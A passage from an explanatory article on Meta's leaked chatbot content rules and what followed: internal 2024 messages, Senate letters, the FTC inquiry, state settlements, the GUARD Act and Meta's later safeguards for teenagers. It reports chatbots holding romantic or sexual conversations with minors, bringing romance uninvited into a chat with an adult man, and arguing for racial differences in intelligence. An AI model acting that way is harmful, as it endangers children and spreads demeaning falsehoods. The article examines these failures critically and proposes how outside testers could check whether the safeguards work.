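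Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that the surest way to keep people using a product is to exploit their desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". A flirtatious chatbot does this easily, and more use brings Meta more advertising revenue.

This explains why Meta might have wanted romantic chatbots for adults. It's less clear that anyone at the company expected romantic chats with young children to make money, given the scandal that was bound to follow. It's easier to defend the more modest criticism that Meta wanted lively companions and its leaders treated caution as a drawback, so staff who might have objected to particular rules had less reason to expect support.

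Internal messages from 2024 support that version. New Mexico's attorney general obtained them for a lawsuit against Meta, and Reuters described them in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors, court filing* (2026), carried by DZRH News. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic characters under 18. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress "choice and non-censorship". In March one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

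Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" he asked.

Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking, and the same messages do contain evidence in Meta's favour. One employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. However, the filing cited no message written by Zuckerberg himself, and the restrictions attributed to him don't rule out non-explicit romance between a chatbot and a teenager. That March, two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18.

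### The link to "woke AI"

Other criticism was political. The day after the Reuters report, The Decoder argued that the leaked rules fitted Meta's push against "woke AI", because the company tolerated racist and sexualised output while it hired Robby Starbuck to deal with complaints about left-wing bias. On this view, Meta worried far more about offending conservatives than about what its chatbots might say to children or about Black people.

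The rule on race is the best evidence for this. Meta had said it wanted Llama 4 to articulate both sides of contentious issues, and a chatbot that will argue for racial differences in intelligence takes that aim very far. Such an argument presents a claim as one side of a debate regardless of the evidence, as did the answer on conversion therapy that GLAAD criticised.

But the reported parts of the standards are undated, so it's unclear whether the rule on race came before or after the political pressure of 2025. Meta's dislike of cautious chatbots is older than that pressure. In April 2024, seven months before Trump won his second term, Clegg said that some people had found Llama 2 "a little stiff and sanctimonious" because it turned down innocent requests (Taipei Times (2024)). The meeting where Zuckerberg reportedly stressed "non-censorship" took place two months before Clegg's remark.

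The political explanation doesn't fit the rules on children well. Conservatives hadn't asked for chatbots that flirt with minors, and Republican senators were among the first to condemn them. A general preference for fewer restrictions explains more of the evidence, because it accounts for both the permissive chatbot rules and the Llama 4 system prompt's instructions against lecturing and refusing. It also doesn't require Meta to have had a partisan aim in either case. The administration's campaign may have given Meta a reason to advertise a preference it already had.

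### Hosting speech and producing it

Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta would permit material like the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. She told Reuters that the legal answers weren't settled, "but morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question."

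When a user posts a racist paragraph on Facebook, Meta can defend leaving it up by appealing to that user's freedom of expression. That defence is weaker if Meta AI writes the paragraph, because Meta's own product has composed the argument and may have made it more persuasive than the user could have. A defender of the rule could reply that the user asked for the paragraph and the chatbot was only a writing tool. This reply has some merit, since students and novelists sometimes need arguments they find repugnant. But it doesn't apply to Big sis Billie, which introduced romance into a conversation with a man who hadn't asked for it.

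Meta had spent two decades writing rules for what people post, where removing too much does serious harm. It may have applied some of that thinking to its chatbots. But a chatbot's refusal doesn't silence anyone, and a child loses nothing of value when Meta AI refuses to flirt with them.

### A mistake or a decision

The reading most favourable to Meta is that drafting and review failed. On this reading, several teams added hundreds of examples, some of them careless, to a long document, and senior staff approved it without checking each one. This is plausible in a large organisation, and it would explain how rules about an eight-year-old could exist alongside a policy against sexualising children.

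The timing is evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Meta changed how its chatbots behaved after the Wall Street Journal tested them in April. In May, many state attorneys general wrote to the company about sexualised content that its celebrity chatbots had shown to children, according to a later letter from the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). If Meta had wanted to know why its chatbots were doing this, it would presumably have checked the rules it trained them on. The passages were still there in August, when Reuters asked about them.

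Each reading is probably right about a different part of the document. The 2024 messages and Meta's later acknowledgement suggest that the company deliberately allowed some romantic talk with teenagers, over the objections of safety staff. Nothing public shows a comparable debate about young children, and the examples involving them may well have been a lapse that nobody senior noticed.

The document's revision history would be the best evidence for testing Meta's account. If somebody added the examples after the recorded approvals, the account largely holds up. If the examples were in the version the lawyers and the chief ethicist approved, the reviewers either missed them or accepted them, and their comments might show which. Markey asked Meta for much of this information in September 2025, including how it added examples to the document and who approved them.

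Training records would show whether contractors marked romantic replies to self-described children as acceptable. If they did, the examples served as policy, regardless of how Meta describes them now.

Outsiders could have raised these objections much earlier if Meta had published its rules. In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison found it understandable that the document was confidential. But he called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on how these systems can be expected to behave, and wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions. Detailed examples can help people find requests that a chatbot will accept, but Meta could withhold those and still publish its general rules on romance with minors, medical falsehoods and racist arguments. That would give parents enough information to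 object to the first of these without reading all 200 pages.

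## The Hawley investigation, other official action and Meta's changes

On 15 August 2025, the day after the Reuters report, Josh Hawley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, asked Meta how the passages about children got into its chatbot rules. Meta had kept the rules confidential, so outsiders had to ask the company to find out.

### What Hawley demanded

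In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) announced that his subcommittee would examine whether Meta's chatbots and other generative AI products exposed children to exploitation, deception or other crimes. It would also look at whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He wanted to know who had approved the rules, how long they had been in effect and what Meta had done to stop the conduct. He told the company to preserve all relevant records and to produce five groups of documents by 19 September:

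- every draft, marked-up revision and final version of the Content Risk Standards, with regional variants and the policies that came before and after them
- a list of the products the standards governed, the guidelines for enforcing them and for judging answers, and the controls protecting minors, including what Meta does when it doesn't know a user's age
- safety reviews, test reports and incident logs that mention minors, romantic role play, in-person meetings, medical advice or self-harm, along with anything Meta prepared for senior leaders about those risks
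- drafts and final versions of what Meta told users, advertisers, app stores, regulators and Congress about the safety of minors and the limits on medical advice
- records of who decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when and why, and what then changed in the products

The drafts would provide the revision history needed to test Meta's claim that the examples about children were a mistake. Oddly, Hawley asked for records of decisions to remove or revise passages but not of decisions to approve them, although approval was the first thing he said he wanted to learn about.

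Hawley's charge of deception is harder to prove than his charge that the rules were bad. He would need a statement that Meta made while the rules were in force and that contradicted them. If Meta had told an app store that its chatbots never engage minors in romance, that would qualify. A statement that it prohibited sexualising children probably wouldn't, because the rules did contain such a limit. Early drafts of such statements could also show whether their writers knew what the rules allowed.

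Hawley also complained that Meta retracted the passages "only after Meta got CAUGHT" (quoted in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, 2025). Meta removed them after Reuters asked about the document, which supports his complaint.

### The hearing and the other companies

The subcommittee held a hearing in September on the harm chatbots had done to children. Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). His absence is weak evidence about the rules, because executives have many reasons to avoid a hostile hearing.

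Three parents testified at the hearing. Their children had used ChatGPT or Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, so the most distressing evidence wasn't about Meta. On 18 September Hawley requested documents from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and further documents from Meta, with a deadline of 17 October. He accused the companies of following the "same playbook" as social media firms by putting engagement ahead of children's safety.

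Extending the investigation was sensible, but it made the case against Meta in particular less certain. Reuters had obtained Meta's rulebook, not Google's or Snap's, so critics were comparing the companies without knowing the others' rules. Hawley's requests could bring those rules to light. If Google's reviewers had considered romantic talk with a child and ruled it out, the leaked passages would show something distinctive about Meta. If Google's rules were similar or didn't address the subject, the passages would look more like an industry-wide failure.

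### The Schatz and Markey letters

Hawley had also signed a letter that ten senators sent to Zuckerberg on 19 August. Eight were Democrats, and the other Republican was Katie Britt of Alabama. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2025), a Democrat from Hawaii, published the letter, in which the senators asked eleven questions and requested answers by 1 September.

The ten senators focused more on Meta's incentives than Hawley, whose letter dealt with possible crimes and deception. They wrote that Meta had strong financial reasons to maximise the time people spend with its chatbots, "including by posing as a child's girlfriend". They asked how safety work affected how long it took to release chatbots, how long Meta thought a minor should spend talking to one, and whether it would stop targeting advertising at users under 18.

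The senators also asked which people or teams had to approve the original policies, a point Hawley's document list had covered only indirectly, and what Meta had changed in its chatbot policies during 2025. A full answer to the second question would help show when Meta adopted the rule on race, and so help test whether it did so in response to that year's political pressure.

The senators first asked whether Meta would commit to keeping its chatbots from attempting romantic relationships with children. A Meta spokesperson replied by restating the ban on sexualised role play between adults and minors that Andy Stone had already cited, according to Chalfant (2025), in *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*. That doesn't answer the question, because a chatbot can tell a 14-year-old that it loves her without saying anything sexual, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot counts as an adult.

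Edward Markey went further on 8 September, asking Meta to bar everyone under 18 from its chatbots until it could show that they wouldn't put children's privacy and safety at risk. He had first asked for this in a letter in September 2023, warning that Meta was "rushing out a product prematurely". Meta replied but, he wrote, ignored his question about whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users. It did confirm that it used teenagers' conversations to train its models. Kevin Martin, a Meta vice president, called it "imperative" to build models on data from teenagers as well as adults.

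Markey's 2023 warning makes it hard for Meta to argue that nobody had raised the risk to minors. But he describes his concerns at the time as privacy and online safety in general, so the letter isn't evidence that Meta knew its own reviewers would approve romantic conversations with children. He also wrote incorrectly in 2025 that Meta hadn't revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. Meta removed the passages shortly before publication, after Reuters asked about them.

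### Where the parties agreed

Senators from both parties condemned romantic chatbots for children, and several of them blamed the pursuit of engagement. They could object to a chatbot flirting with an eight-year-old without agreeing on what neutrality means, but they had no similar agreement about political bias. GLAAD and Meta could disagree about whether the same answer on conversion therapy was right to present two sides, because they had different ideas of what a fair chatbot should do.

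The agreement extended a little beyond children and romance. Hawley and Britt signed a complaint that Meta's rules allowed statements demeaning people for their sex, disability or religion, less than a month after a Republican president issued an order against "woke AI". Since a politician can evidently object to both such statements and "woke AI", the bipartisan reaction to the leak doesn't support either side in the argument about Llama 4's political lean.

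### Regulators and the states

On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies through their national association. They argued that conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it isn't excusable just because a machine does it. Their argument is close to Evelyn Douek's distinction between hosting speech and producing it.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September. It ordered seven companies, including Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, to explain how they approve characters, test for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law, so the orders are not evidence that Meta did anything wrong.

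The states' largest action against Meta concerned social media. In August 2026 the company settled with 51 attorneys general for what news reports put at $17 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brought the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). According to the California Attorney General, the underlying claims were that features of Instagram and Facebook drive compulsive use by young people and that Meta misled the public about the risks.

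According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*, thirty-three states brought that case in 2023. The chatbot rules leaked two years later, so the settlement sum does not measure harm done by Meta AI. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called chatbots "a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected AI companies to face growing pressure from the states.

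The social media case has some indirect relevance. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which showed that the company understood the risks its designs posed to minors. Critics can fairly cite this as a precedent for Meta going ahead despite internal warnings, but it doesn't show that chatbots affect children as social media feeds do. A chatbot composes each reply for one child rather than ranking other people's posts, so researchers would have to study its effects separately.

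New Mexico's separate lawsuit is more useful on chatbots because it brought out the 2024 messages in which Meta's staff argued about romantic companions for minors. Those messages are direct evidence of how Meta made its decisions. The nearly $1 billion judgment that New Mexico won in August 2026 is much weaker evidence, because the case covered child safety on Meta's platforms more broadly. New Mexico's attorney general said the multistate settlement left out child protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

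One term of the multistate settlement could still matter for chatbots. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta committed to building a model that detects users under 13, and the attorneys general agreed not to pursue certain privacy claims over the data it needs for this. A chatbot can't treat an eight-year-old differently if Meta believes the user is 25, so better detection would help if Meta also applies it to its chatbots.

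### Hawley's bill and its rivals

In October 2025, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interaction, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). All chatbots would have to disclose that they are neither human nor qualified professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them towards self-harm or violence.

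By December, five Republicans, including Hawley, and seven Democrats supported the bill, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026.

If the GUARD Act had been law in 2025, its ban on AI companions for minors would have mattered more for Meta than its criminal penalties. Meta's rules allowed "romantic or sensual" talk, much of which isn't sexually explicit. The sexual offence also applies only to conduct done "knowingly", according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, so a company could argue that it didn't know the user was a child.

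The Record also reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. Their worry is reasonable, because the phrase "emotional interactions" could cover a tutoring program that encourages a discouraged student or an assistant that responds kindly to a teenager whose dog has died. An age-based ban also gives companies a reason to check everyone's age, including that of adults who would prefer not to hand over identification.

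In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes a wider case against bans, arguing that lawmakers are copying measures that didn't work for social media, such as age verification and content restrictions. Nearly 100 state chatbot bills had been introduced by August 2026, so companies could also face conflicting rules. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

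This is a good argument against banning every companion chatbot, but a weak one against banning romance with minors, which is a documented harm with a fairly targeted remedy. A 15-year-old may benefit from talking to a chatbot about a bad day at school, but it's hard to see what they gain from its declarations of love. A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted comes closer to that narrower approach. It would prohibit romantic interactions with children and encouragement of self-harm, and require safeguards for parents (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In June, John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a broader framework that also covers privacy (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

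Members of Congress agree more on the harm to children online than on a law to address it. The House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reported that nearly every state attorney general was still urging Congress to legislate two months after the Meta settlement.

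### What Meta changed

Meanwhile, Meta changed its products several times. Most of the changes depend on Meta knowing a user's age, parents using its supervision tools, or both.

| Date | Change | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta begins training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and limits which AI characters they can use | The user's age, and the model following its training |
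| October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls, including a switch to turn off private chats with AI characters | The user's age, and parents using the switch |
| January 2026 | Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version is ready | The user's age |
| July 2026 | Meta introduces alerts to parents about suicide and self-harm, and extends a stricter content setting to Meta AI | The user's age, parents using supervision, and for alerts the detection of risky chats |
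| October 2026 | Meta extends parental supervision to the Meta AI app | The user's age, and parents using supervision |

According to the messages in the New Mexico case, Meta's staff had "pushed hard" by March 2024 for a parental control much like the switch announced in October 2025. Meta took at least 19 months to offer it to parents.

The January suspension was the most drastic step and the closest to what Markey had wanted. It removed a whole category of chatbot from teenagers' accounts instead of relying on chatbots to avoid flirting. But teenagers could still use Meta AI, the assistant that had held sexual conversations with teenage test accounts in 2025.

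The July alerts address a different danger from the one in the leaked rules. According to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026), Meta built an AI system to flag conversations suggesting that a teenager may be considering suicide or self-harm, and a person reviews each one before Meta notifies the parents. The alerts went first to parents using Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Meta also said it was building a way to contact first responders when someone appeared to be at imminent risk.

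An invented example shows why human review is necessary. If teenagers have a million conversations and 500 involve a real risk, a system that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 450 conversations correctly and 9,995 by mistake. Without review, about 24 of every 25 alerts would frighten a family unnecessarily. Careful reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but they never see the 50 risky conversations the system missed. Meta has said it will "err on the side of caution" when a teenager's intent is unclear, which should mean fewer missed cases among the flagged conversations but more unnecessary alerts.

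In October Meta began letting parents worldwide monitor and restrict what their teenagers do in its separate Meta AI app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). This closed an obvious gap, but it doesn't help teenagers whose parents have never opened the settings, and those teenagers may be the ones who spend the most time confiding in a chatbot.

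ABC News reports that OpenAI announced parental controls with notifications in 2025 and that ChatGPT estimates users' ages to apply extra protections to those under 18. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and disables accounts that appear to belong to minors. Its policy is the simplest to state, but a 16-year-old who gets past its checks is using a product meant for adults. Meta and OpenAI admit teenagers, so they have to make their products safe for them.

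To find out whether Meta's safeguards work, independent testers would need to distinguish training failures from age-detection failures. They could register some accounts as 14-year-olds and others as adults, have the "adults" mention that they are in eighth grade, and hold the same long conversations on both. If Meta AI turned down romance only on the teenage accounts, its training would be working but its age detection would not. If it flirted on both, the training would have failed as well. The testers should also report how many conversations they held, because Meta dismissed the Wall Street Journal's tests in 2025 as "manufactured".

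Meta seems to find this kind of test informative about competitors' chatbots. Its contractors reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). If Meta published those results beside its own chatbots' answers to the same prompts, parents could compare the companies.
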